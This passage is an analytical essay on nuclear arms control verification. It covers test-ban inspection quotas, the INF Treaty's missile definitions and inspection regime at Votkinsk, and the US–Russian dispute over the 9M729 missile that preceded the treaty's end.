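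Coe and Vaynman take the INF case to show that a deal becomes possible when inspections become less dangerous. New equipment and narrower inspection rights reduced the danger, but the Soviet divisions were as weak after the Politburo meeting as before it, so part of the change was in leaders' judgment of what they could safely reveal. Because such judgments can change, researchers could misuse them to fit any outcome, calling the trade-off severe whenever talks fail and mild whenever they succeed. Records from before an agreement, such as those of the 1986 meeting, are the best protection against that.

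### Does domestic politics explain more?

Many earlier scholars thought that domestic opponents, more than fear of espionage, prevented arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mainly disagreed about how likely the other side was to cheat and how much harm cheating would do. If inspections did not reduce a state's security, a government could satisfy its hawks by demanding as many as they wanted, and its rival would have no reason to refuse.

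This works only if the hawks mean what they say. People who want to keep a weapon will reject any agreement to give it up, but they may find it easier to complain about verification than to say so. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, argues that opponents of a nuclear test ban exaggerated the uncertainties in American monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw. The main obstacle, according to the article, was that several administrations did not want further limits on testing.

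The Soviet decision to accept inspections also involved domestic politics. Inspections threatened to embarrass military leaders and gave Mikhail Gorbachev a way to supervise them more closely. It is hard to separate this explanation from one based on national security, because a general may describe a danger to his own position as a danger to the country.

Coe and Vaynman's theory seems to explain which weapons states limit and what monitoring they accept better than domestic politics does. Domestic politics better explains why one government accepts a level of uncertainty that another rejects. Coe and Vaynman's documents show that officials took the risks of inspection seriously, but don't show that these risks always decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, though this doesn't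 mean that the trade-off caused that share of arming.

### Three inspections or seven

The hardest verification problem in the test ban talks was underground testing, because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The talks began with some agreement on how to monitor a ban. Goodby recalls that Soviet scientists had accepted a monitoring system and that the governments came close to a deal in 1960.

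The American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky says in an ADST oral history (2016) that Washington would not accept any plan without on-site inspection. If instruments recorded a suspicious tremor, a team had to be able to visit the site. The governments then argued for years about how many visits to allow. Most of the figures below come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | Annual inspections the United States wanted | Annual inspections the Soviet Union would allow |
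|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | None |
| November 1962 | About 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No new figure | None |

The figures for November 1962 come from a private meeting between the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the Americans had based their earlier demands on one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year on Soviet territory, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, so Washington wanted the number to rise to as many as 20.

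Dean told Kuznetsov that better research had allowed the Americans to ask for fewer inspections. But he thought a quota of two or three would in practice mean one, because the inspecting side would never want to use its last inspection. Kuznetsov rejected any fixed link between unidentified events and inspections. He later claimed that Dean had offered to accept three, which Dean firmly denied.

To see what the numbers meant, suppose that there are 60 unidentified events in a year and that either one or five of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site.

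| Inspections per year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, or worse if they had failed to find proof. Either way, the chance of detection rises gradually with the number of inspections, so there is no threshold at which a ban becomes verifiable. Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, the right number depends on how much a secret test would help the cheat and how much the cheat would lose if the ban collapsed, neither of which seismologists could estimate.

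Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the three inspections Moscow offered and the seven Washington asked for as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even American officials disagreed on the number. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that the two sides had already conceded the main points, since Washington had admitted that a few inspections were enough by asking for only seven, and Moscow had admitted that it could tolerate some by offering three.

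Fear of espionage cannot easily explain the gap between three inspections and seven, because if three were safe for the Soviet Union, it is hard to see how four more could have been a serious danger. It may explain a less famous part of the dispute, which was whether the Soviet Union could refuse an inspection. The Soviet Union was offering inspections by invitation, while the United States wanted a guaranteed right to inspect. Dean could not tell from the Soviet terms whether inspectors would have that right.

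On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. They replied that they preferred a complete ban on nuclear tests but would accept a partial one without inspections. The treaty signed that August therefore did not ban underground tests, and all three governments continued to carry them out.

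### Who decides what is adequate

The dispute over inspections outlasted the 1963 treaty. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher examines why arguments about verification kept returning in test ban negotiations from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. According to Daley's summary of the book, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but political leaders still decide how much remaining risk to accept.

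A state could try to hide a nuclear test by cavity decoupling, which means exploding the bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The method was real, but nobody was sure how well a state could use it in secret. The state would need to find suitable rock, dig the cavity without attracting attention, and keep radioactive material from escaping. Opponents of a test ban emphasised that such a test might go undetected, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and what the state would lose if it were caught. Better instruments could settle only some of the two sides' technical claims.

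American negotiators later tried to define how much verification was enough. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze's test from the INF talks of the 1980s, which required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. This test is close to Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement, and it leaves officials to judge which violations are significant and how long a response would take. During the later START negotiations, Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. This made the standard stricter, regardless of what the instruments of the time could detect.

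## How the INF Treaty made banned missiles identifiable

Missiles are easier to monitor than underground explosions because they are large objects that a state has to build, move and store. The INF negotiators' hardest problem was that a missile they banned looked very much like one they allowed.

### From the SS-20 to zero

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. It replaced older missiles that carried one warhead each. According to the State Department's history of the treaty, the SS-20's range of 5,000 kilometres covered western Europe, the Middle East and most of Asia. In the United States, it could reach only Alaska.

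NATO responded in December 1979 with the "dual-track" decision. It planned to put 572 American missiles in western Europe from December 1983: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. In the meantime, the United States would try to negotiate limits on such missiles with Moscow.

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option". The United States would cancel its planned deployment of missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range missiles, which were already in service. Moscow refused and proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French nuclear forces counting towards the Western total. The Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983.

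Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed on a ceiling of 100 warheads each on intermediate-range missiles, with none in Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate these missiles everywhere. He also agreed to eliminate missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, which the United States had wanted to limit because they could do many of the same jobs as intermediate-range missiles, as the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains.

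The last obstacle was West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles, whose nuclear warheads belonged to the United States. Moscow wanted the treaty to cover those warheads, but Washington refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle its missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. His promise never became part of the treaty, but it allowed the negotiators to finish.

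### Why Moscow accepted unequal cuts

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States. The figures below come from the official inspection history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Soviet missile | Range class | Number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Intermediate | 654 |
| SS-4 | Intermediate | 149 |
| SS-5 | Intermediate | 6 |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise missile, never deployed) | Intermediate | 80 |
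| SS-12 | Shorter | 718 |
| SS-23 | Shorter | 239 |
| Total | | 1,846 |

Most of the gap came from shorter-range missiles, of which the United States had none deployed. The two sides had similar numbers of deployed intermediate-range missiles in November 1987, 470 Soviet and 429 American, but each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American missile carried one.

A simple count also leaves out what each side feared. American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory, while the SS-20 could not reach the American mainland. According to Deep Cuts' *Securing and Expanding Past Achievements in INF Arms Control*, the ban on ballistic missiles eased Russian concern that command centres in Moscow could be attacked with extremely short warning. The ban also eased a similar concern among America's European allies. Each side could therefore gain by trading away missiles that it valued less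 than its rival feared them.

Moscow still made large concessions. Sokov notes that the Soviet Union was ahead in ground-launched missiles, while NATO was ahead in those launched from ships and aircraft. The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, and it did not limit British or French forces.

Sokov attributes Moscow's eventual acceptance of zero missiles to a wholesale change in Soviet policy at home and abroad, whereas many people in the West credited NATO's firmness. The timing supports him, since Moscow agreed more than three years after the American missiles arrived, and only after a change of leader. The deployment did give the United States something to trade, but Moscow first responded by building up its own missiles and preparing to base some in Chukotka, in the far north-east, within range of America's Pacific states. Sokov adds that most Russians now regard Gorbachev's foreign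 and defence policy as a failure.

### What counted as a banned missile

The treaty listed existing missiles by name, so nobody had to work out the range of a missile such as the SS-20. Negotiators wrote two rules to cover any new missile.

The INF Treaty defined the range of a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, as the longest distance over which its owner had tested it. A rival could measure that distance by tracking the tests. A missile that had flown 6,000 kilometres was therefore outside the ban, even if it could also hit a target 2,000 kilometres away.

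A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, and its owner can end a test long before the fuel runs out. The INF Treaty therefore defined its range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, measured along its path over the Earth's surface. Testing a long-range cruise missile over a short distance did not make it legal, but a rival watching the test could not easily tell how much fuel was left.

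As in SALT II, the rules applied to whole types of missiles and launchers. If one missile of a type was intermediate-range, all missiles of that type counted as intermediate-range. If one launcher had ever contained or fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for that missile.

The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, even if they closely resembled banned ones. Navies sometimes test their missiles on land, so the treaty made an exception for such tests. A missile intended for a ship did not count as "ground-launched" if it was tested at a test site from a fixed launcher that was used only for testing and could be distinguished from launchers for ground-launched missiles. The exception did not cover tests from a truck.

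The treaty exempted missiles developed and tested only to intercept objects in the air or in space. It also exempted research rockets if they used different stages from the banned missiles and flew from fixed, above-ground launchers at listed sites. Each side could have up to 35 of these launchers. The United States listed 30 and the Soviet Union five. Inspectors had no right to visit the research sites, but each side had to give ten days' notice of a launch.

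Both governments also banned missiles with conventional warheads. From outside, such a missile may look exactly like a nuclear one, and its owner may be able to swap the warheads. To check a ban on nuclear missiles alone, inspectors would have had to examine the warheads, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. FAS's *INF Treaty Mission*, a chapter of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), points out that defining the missiles by range banned the whole category. While the treaty lasted, neither side could build, test or own a ground-launched missile in this range, whatever warhead it carried.

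In May 1988, before the treaty took effect, the two governments confirmed that it also covered weapons based on future technologies. They defined a weapon as any device designed to damage or destroy its target, which left unarmed drones legal.

Both sides gave up little by banning conventional missiles in 1987, because they thought of the types of missile the treaty covered as nuclear weapons. Sokov argues that the treaty's scope suited that period but became less relevant as states came to rely on accurate conventional missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

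### Why a ban was easier to check than a ceiling

The Reykjavik ceiling of 100 warheads would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia. An American analyst who saw one there would not have known whether the Soviet Union had 33 or 53. Under a complete ban, once the superpowers had destroyed all the missiles it covered, a single working SS-20 anywhere would be a violation.

Suppose that the Soviet Union has 20 illegal missiles and that the United States has a 5 per cent chance of spotting each one in a given year. Under a ban, the chance of finding at least one is

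1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Under the ceiling, the Soviet Union would have 53 missiles, including the 20 illegal ones. If each were equally easy to spot, the Americans would expect to see two or three a year, and those sightings would not show that the Soviet Union was cheating.

A limit on missile numbers is easier to check if the permitted missiles have to stay in declared places, because any missile found elsewhere is then illegal. The INF Treaty used this rule during the three years when the missiles were being destroyed. But a permitted force still needs factories, spare parts, trained crews and test flights, which can help to hide illegal missiles, whereas under the treaty's ban any test flight was a violation.

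A ban limited to Europe would have been weaker because the SS-20 was mobile, and the Soviet Union could have moved missiles from Asia to Europe in a crisis. The United States therefore insisted on worldwide limits throughout the talks.

Schelling's worry about hidden weapons after deep cuts mattered less for the INF Treaty, because both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, many of which could hit the same targets. A few hidden SS-20s would have changed little, so the two superpowers could tolerate some uncertainty.

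### A banned missile inside a permitted one

The SS-25, which Russians call the Topol, had a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, so the treaty allowed it. Like the SS-20, it could be launched from the truck that carried it. The same plant in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled both missiles.

FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how similar the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. Their first stages looked alike, their launch canisters were close in size and weight, and they left the factory in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. An inspector had to look inside the canister to see either difference.

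The treaty preserved the visible differences between permitted and banned missiles. Each side could build a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable, but it could not build one with two such stages. The Soviet Union could therefore keep making the SS-25, which already had one lookalike stage, but could not redesign its second stage to look like the SS-20's.

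The Soviet Union might still have cheated by hiding SS-20s at SS-25 bases. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask it to open the roofs of the missile garages at one base. Within six hours, Soviet crews had to bring out every missile on its launcher for satellites to see, and they had to leave the missiles there until 12 hours after the request. This right lasted three years at most, and would end sooner if a treaty on long-range weapons took effect.

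American inspectors could also visit former SS-20 bases, including any that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25. They could not open the SS-25's canister, but they could measure it and use radiation detectors. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so radiation readings could help distinguish the two missiles.

### Watching the factory gates

The other danger was that an SS-20 might leave the Votkinsk plant inside an SS-25 canister. The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors outside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

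The plant had to send all large vehicles out through one gate, with no more than one road and one railway line. It could have two other exits, which the Americans monitored with sensors. The treaty's inspection protocol sets out what happened at the main gate:

1. Before a shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 reached the gate, the Soviets declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least that large and heavy.
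2. The inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, they let it go.
3. If the Soviets had declared no missile, the inspectors could look inside the vehicle. The Soviets had to show that any large container in it did not hold a banned missile.
4. If the Soviets had declared a missile, the inspectors could weigh and measure its canister and make an image of the contents.
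5. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened at the front. They measured the stages while the missile stayed inside.

Suppose the plant ships 80 missiles a year and the inspectors open eight canisters at random. If one canister contains an SS-20, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten contain SS-20s, they have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. Random openings could therefore deter large-scale cheating, but a machine that imaged every canister could deter even a single attempt.

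An SS-20 without its canister or front section was smaller than the objects the Americans planned to inspect, so it could have left the plant uninspected. In May 1988 the Soviet Union promised not to ship anything between the size of that stripped-down missile and the smallest object subject to inspection while the Americans were monitoring the plant.

The United States did not assemble any permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned missile, so the Soviet Union did not face a similar problem. For reciprocity, the treaty still let Soviet inspectors watch Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. They could stop, weigh and measure large vehicles leaving the plant. Both sides would lose their monitoring rights if, after the treaty's second year, neither assembled a permitted missile of this kind for 12 months in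 a row.

Keeping inspectors outside the plants limited what they could learn about other weapons. Inspectors at Votkinsk also could not tell whether the Soviet Union was assembling SS-20s elsewhere.

### Declarations and visits

Inspectors needed a list to check against, so the two governments exchanged the numbers and locations of their missiles and launchers when they signed the treaty, along with technical data, photographs and site maps. FAS counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. Each side updated its data when the treaty took effect in June 1988 and every six months after that.

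The governments also had to report movements. A missile or launcher could spend no more than 25 days in transit. Within 48 hours of its arrival, the owner had to report its route, including its location at least once every four days during the transit. Each side gave 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors checked | When or how often |
|---|---|---|
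| Baseline | Whether the declared numbers were right | Once at each eligible site, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Whether the owner destroyed its missiles and equipment as agreed | Throughout the destruction |
| Closeout | Whether banned activity at a site had ended | Within 60 days of the site's scheduled closure |
| Short-notice | Whether declared or former sites held banned missiles or equipment | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
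| Gate monitoring | Whether banned missiles were leaving a plant | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

The annual quotas allowed each side about 185 short-notice inspections in total. A team had to give at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival, and named the site at least four hours after it was due to land. Within an hour of learning the site, the host had to stop removing missiles and related equipment from it. The host therefore had at least 20 hours' warning of an inspection, but no more than an hour to empty the site once it knew which one would be inspected.

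A team of up to ten people then had 24 hours to search the site, or up to 32 if the host agreed. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. They could not take photographs themselves during these visits, but they could ask their escorts to, and each side kept a copy of every photograph.

The first visits also gave inspectors reference measurements. They chose items of each type at random, usually from a group of at least eight to 12, then weighed and measured them. They could later compare a suspicious object with their own measurements of a real SS-20 stage instead of relying on figures Soviet officials supplied.

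Inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared, including those it had since closed. Each side had to use satellites and other intelligence to look for secret sites.

### Destroying the missiles

The two sides destroyed their missiles in stages, which reduced the danger that one would disarm first and find that the other had stopped. After 29 months, each side's deployed missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads in total, which meant at most 60 SS-20s or 180 American missiles. The governments had to remove missiles from their bases in complete military units, so neither could keep its best units intact while scrapping spare parts.

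Soviet crews blew up SS-20s in their canisters or burned their stages, then crushed what was left. They cut the launching equipment in two away from its joints, so that it would be harder to put back together, and sawed at least 78 centimetres off the back of each truck's chassis. American crews cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. At the bases, the foundations of destroyed missile shelters had to stay visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had seen them.

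The treaty also allowed each side to destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them during the first six months. The owner could not collect flight data from these launches, except for safety, because the data would have let it use the launches as tests. Each side could keep 15 disabled missiles for display.

The treaty let each government remove the warhead's nuclear device and the guidance system before a missile reached the destruction site. This protected two of the most secret parts from foreign inspectors, but it also meant that the treaty eliminated missiles without necessarily reducing the number of nuclear devices.

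The Soviet Union had eliminated its last shorter-range missiles by 27 October 1989, about a month before the deadline. Crews blew up the last SS-20s in May 1991 and eliminated the final launchers on 28 May, four days before the three-year deadline. According to FAS, the United States had sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet destruction.

### Errors and disputes

Some of the first problems were errors in the paperwork. The United States had declared 689 intermediate-range missiles and corrected the number to 695 in May 1988. The Soviet Union corrected the location of a destruction site. Because these errors came to light before the treaty took effect, neither side had to decide during an inspection whether the other was lying.

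The same month, the two sides settled which buildings inspectors could enter and the smallest objects they could look for. The treaty also created a Special Verification Commission, where either side could raise later problems. In December 1988 the commission agreed on procedures at Votkinsk.

The most serious dispute over the inspections was about CargoScan, the X-ray machine that the Americans wanted to use on railcars leaving Votkinsk. The Moscow Times (2015) attributes the machine's late arrival to its technical complexity and to long negotiations over details. U.S. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

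In February 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about the X-ray machine's safety, its operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. They may also have worried about what the images would reveal, since the missiles being scanned were among their newest. The American site commander replied that the treaty and a recent agreement already gave him the right to use the machine.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. By mutual agreement, it stayed in a building inside the American compound for eight days while the two governments discussed what to do. On 9 March the Soviets announced they were taking it away. The inspectors photographed it and had its canister opened. Two more missiles left the same day after a manual inspection, without being scanned.

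Secretary of State Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days, the experts agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the treaty. By the end of March, it was scanning railcars, according to FAS.

The inspectors could handle this dispute partly because they could still measure the railcars and open the first canister while the scanner was idle, which made it harder to hide an SS-20. Both governments also wanted the treaty to work when they settled the dispute, so the settlement is weaker evidence of how the same procedures would have performed between governments that did not.

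When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, six of its successor states had sites open to inspection. The United States agreed new arrangements for costs, communications and entry points. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took an active part in later inspections.

### Why inspections ended after 13 years

The treaty had no end date, but the negotiators limited its inspections to thirteen years, with three for destroying the missiles and ten for checking that neither side had brought them back. They reduced the annual quota of inspections in steps, which made sense because bases were closing and the inspectors' main job was to confirm that a known stock of missiles was gone.

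A state could still build a new missile after the inspectors left. More years of inspections could have helped detect it only if the state had put it at a declared site or assembled it at a plant with monitors at the gate. The negotiators had relied from the beginning on intelligence agencies to find missiles anywhere else.

Inspections and gate monitoring under the treaty stopped on 1 June 2001, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Both sides still had to report changes in their data and obey the ban. The ban lasted until the United States withdrew in August 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile.

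## The dispute over banned missiles and the end of the INF Treaty

In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that the public finding gave neither the missile's name nor the date of the violation. The United States did not publish the Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, and did not explain how the tests broke the treaty until a year after that.

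### Two tests of one missile

Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave the explanation in a November 2018 statement to reporters, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said that Russia first flew the 9M729 "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, so each flight could look legitimate by itself.

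| What an observer sees | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A flight of well over 500 km from a fixed test launcher | The missile is meant for ships or aircraft, which the treaty lets a state test on land |
| A flight of under 500 km from a mobile launcher | The missile cannot fly far enough to break the ban |
| Both flights, by the same type of missile | None, because a truck can launch a missile that flies a banned distance |

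The treaty limited how far a cruise missile was able to fly, so the short test flight did not show that the 9M729 complied. To make its case, the United States had to show that Russia had used the same missile in both kinds of test. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this would require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight.

The missile's designer, Novator, was also developing similar but permitted cruise missiles, which Russia tested at the same site. Coats thought Russia had counted on those programmes for cover, and if so, the cover worked for several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* quotes 2015 testimony by Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official. She said the United States knew about the tests from 2008 but at first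 had no reason to rule out a missile for ships or aircraft. It realised only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. American officials first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and Russia reportedly began deploying the missile in December 2016.

### Russia's denial and the display of January 2019

Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 missile existed until the United States published its name. Russia then said that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres, and that it had flown slightly less than that in a maximum-range launch in September 2017.

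On 23 January 2019 the Russian military invited foreign attachés and journalists to a briefing near Moscow. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, described the 9M729 as a new version of the permitted 9M728. According to TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, he said that a more powerful warhead and new guidance system had made it heavier and 53 centimetres longer, cutting its range by 10 kilometres. He said the factory loaded the fuel and troops could not add more.

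American and NATO officials stayed away and called the briefing a public relations event. Attendees saw a launcher and launch canisters but no missile, as TWZ's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* pointed out.

Even the missile itself would not have settled the argument. A cruise missile in steady flight covers a distance of roughly

K × ln(weight with fuel ÷ weight without fuel),

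where K depends on its speed, shape and engine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 5,000 kilometres and the missile weighs 1,300 kilograms without fuel. With 130 kilograms of fuel it can fly about 480 kilometres. If its body is half a metre wide, an extra 53 centimetres could hold about 80 kilograms more, which would raise the range to about 750 kilometres. The same space could also hold a larger warhead, as Russia said it did. From outside, the two missiles would look identical.

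Watching a flight would not have shown the missile's full range either, since a cruise missile can land with fuel left. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not let the United States confirm how far it could fly. That is true of a brief inspection, but inspectors who could measure the fuel tank and test the engine would have learned much more. For that, Russia would have had to show them the inside of a new weapon.

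Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought the briefing did provide new information. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (Podvig, 2019), he noted that a cutaway diagram showed almost the same fuel tank and engine in the 9M729 and the 9M728. If the diagram was accurate, the 9M729's extra length was not for fuel. But this supports the 480-kilometre range given for the 9M729 only if the 9M728 really was limited to 490 kilometres, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who thought the 9M728 might fly several times farther than the 360 kilometres it had covered in tests.

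Matveyevsky also said that no surface-to-surface missile other than long-range strategic missiles had flown a banned distance from the Kapustin Yar test site between 2008 and 2014. Podvig considered this the most important claim of the day, because it appeared to contradict the American account of the fixed-launcher tests. He wanted Washington to state exactly which part of Matveyevsky's claim was false. He also saw a possible gap in the claim, since the Russian table of launches left out naval missiles and Russia must have tested its Kalibr naval cruise missile somewhere.

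The evidence made public by 2019 favoured the American charge without proving it. Administrations of both American parties had reached the same conclusion, and NATO allies endorsed it after seeing US intelligence. Russia was also slow to admit that the missile existed, which supports the charge. The war in Ukraine may have provided stronger evidence on the range. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at their country and that one had travelled more than 1,200 kilometres. If they were right, the 480-kilometre range Russia had claimed was false for the missiles it was using by then, though it could have changed the design after 2019.

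The launcher was easier to identify. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis had worried that Russia was firing the 9M729 from the standard launcher for its permitted Iskander missiles. He called this "a treaty compliance nightmare" because one banned missile would then make every launcher of that type illegal (The Moscow Times, 2017). At the briefing, Russia showed a separate launcher that held four 9M729s, while the older one held two 9M728s, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. If Russia used only the new launcher for the 9M729, outsiders could have counted these launchers, and Russia could have scrapped the system while keeping the rest of its Iskander force.

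### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia had three complaints of its own. The most serious was about the Mk 41, a launcher that the US Navy uses on ships for both missile-defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. In 2016 the United States opened a missile-defence site in Romania with Mk 41 launchers, and it planned another in Poland. A Tomahawk can fly well over 500 kilometres. Russia argued that the treaty banned any land-based launcher able to fire a Tomahawk, whatever the launcher contained.

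The United States replied that the land-based launchers lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. It also argued that the treaty's wording banned launchers for ground-launched missiles, whereas the Tomahawk was a naval missile. The Congressional Research Service accepts this reading but calls the definitions "somewhat circular", since a missile becomes ground-launched by being launched from the ground.

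Kevin Ryan (2017), a retired American general, was less convinced. He pointed out in *After the INF Treaty* that the treaty treated launchers and support equipment as separate items and banned both, so removing the software did not make the launcher legal if it could still hold and fire a Tomahawk. He recommended permanent, visible changes to the launchers in Romania. SALT II had used visible differences to distinguish bombers, but the INF Treaty did not require them for these launchers.

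On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a Mk 41 launcher on land in California. The test therefore did not violate the treaty, and the Pentagon said that the launcher differed from the system in Romania. But the test showed that a Mk 41 could fire a cruise missile from land, and it remained unclear how much work it would take to convert the Romanian launchers. Russia had reason to worry about that, but it never produced evidence that the United States had put a Tomahawk in one of them.

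Russia's second complaint was about the rockets that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests. One of them, the Hera, used motors from old Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Washington replied that the treaty allowed such rockets for research and that none had ever carried a weapon. This is a good defence of the Hera, because the exception covered existing types of rocket stage. Ryan thought it might not cover a newer family of targets with newly developed stages, and recommended a review. The targets could have given American engineers experience with banned types of missile, but nobody showed that the United States had turned one into a weapon.

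The third complaint was about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and a drone fits that description. American officials answered that drones, unlike missiles, return and can be used again. Ryan agreed and added that the treaty banned missiles, not everything that shared some of their features. Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, thought that long-range drones fit the definition but were more like aircraft. In *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty* (Arbatov, 2018), he recommended updating the treaty's text, since neither country was going to give up drones.

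Ryan saw a similarity between the Mk 41 and the 9M729, which press reports described as a land version of the Kalibr. Both states had moved naval missile technology ashore, where the treaty's exemption for ships no longer applied. But if the reports were right, Russia had tested and deployed a banned missile, whereas the United States had a launcher that might be able to fire one.

### Secret evidence and no judge

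The treaty's inspections, which covered only declared sites, had ended in 2001, several years before the first suspicious test. After 2001 neither side had a routine way to examine a missile or launcher that worried it.

American officials told Russia the test coordinates, the companies involved and the designation of the launcher's chassis, but they did not publish their flight data. State Department officials told Ryan they were protecting their sources and methods. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the missile. An accuser in this position must choose between convincing outsiders and keeping its ability to detect the next violation.

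The secrecy also slowed the allies. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment". In December, after more American briefings, NATO's foreign ministers stated the violation as fact. They had seen more evidence than the public, but they also had a political reason to support the United States, which had by then announced that it would leave the treaty.

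No independent body could examine the evidence and decide who was right. In November 2016 the United States convened the treaty's Special Verification Commission, which had not met for more than a decade. The parties repeated their accusations there and again at a second meeting in December 2017, but the commission had no power to rule on them. It had helped with the practical problems of 1988, when both governments accepted that the banned missiles existed and wanted to get rid of them.

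The last serious talks took place in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly a banned distance if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

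Arbatov had proposed a more practical exchange three months earlier. The United States would use launchers that looked different from those that could fire Tomahawks, or let Russia inspect the Romanian site at short notice. Russia would open its new missile units to similar inspections, in which the Americans could measure the launch tubes or fuel sections. Visible differences could have largely settled the argument about the Mk 41. Tube measurements would have been much weaker evidence about the 9M729, as the example of the extra 53 centimetres shows. Russia also could not easily explain away the long flights the United States said it had already seen.

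### Had both sides lost interest?

The missiles may have triggered the treaty's end without being its main cause. Russian leaders had disliked the treaty for years. In 2007 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year Russia, with American support, proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, but no other country joined. Sokov believes Moscow later came close to withdrawing.

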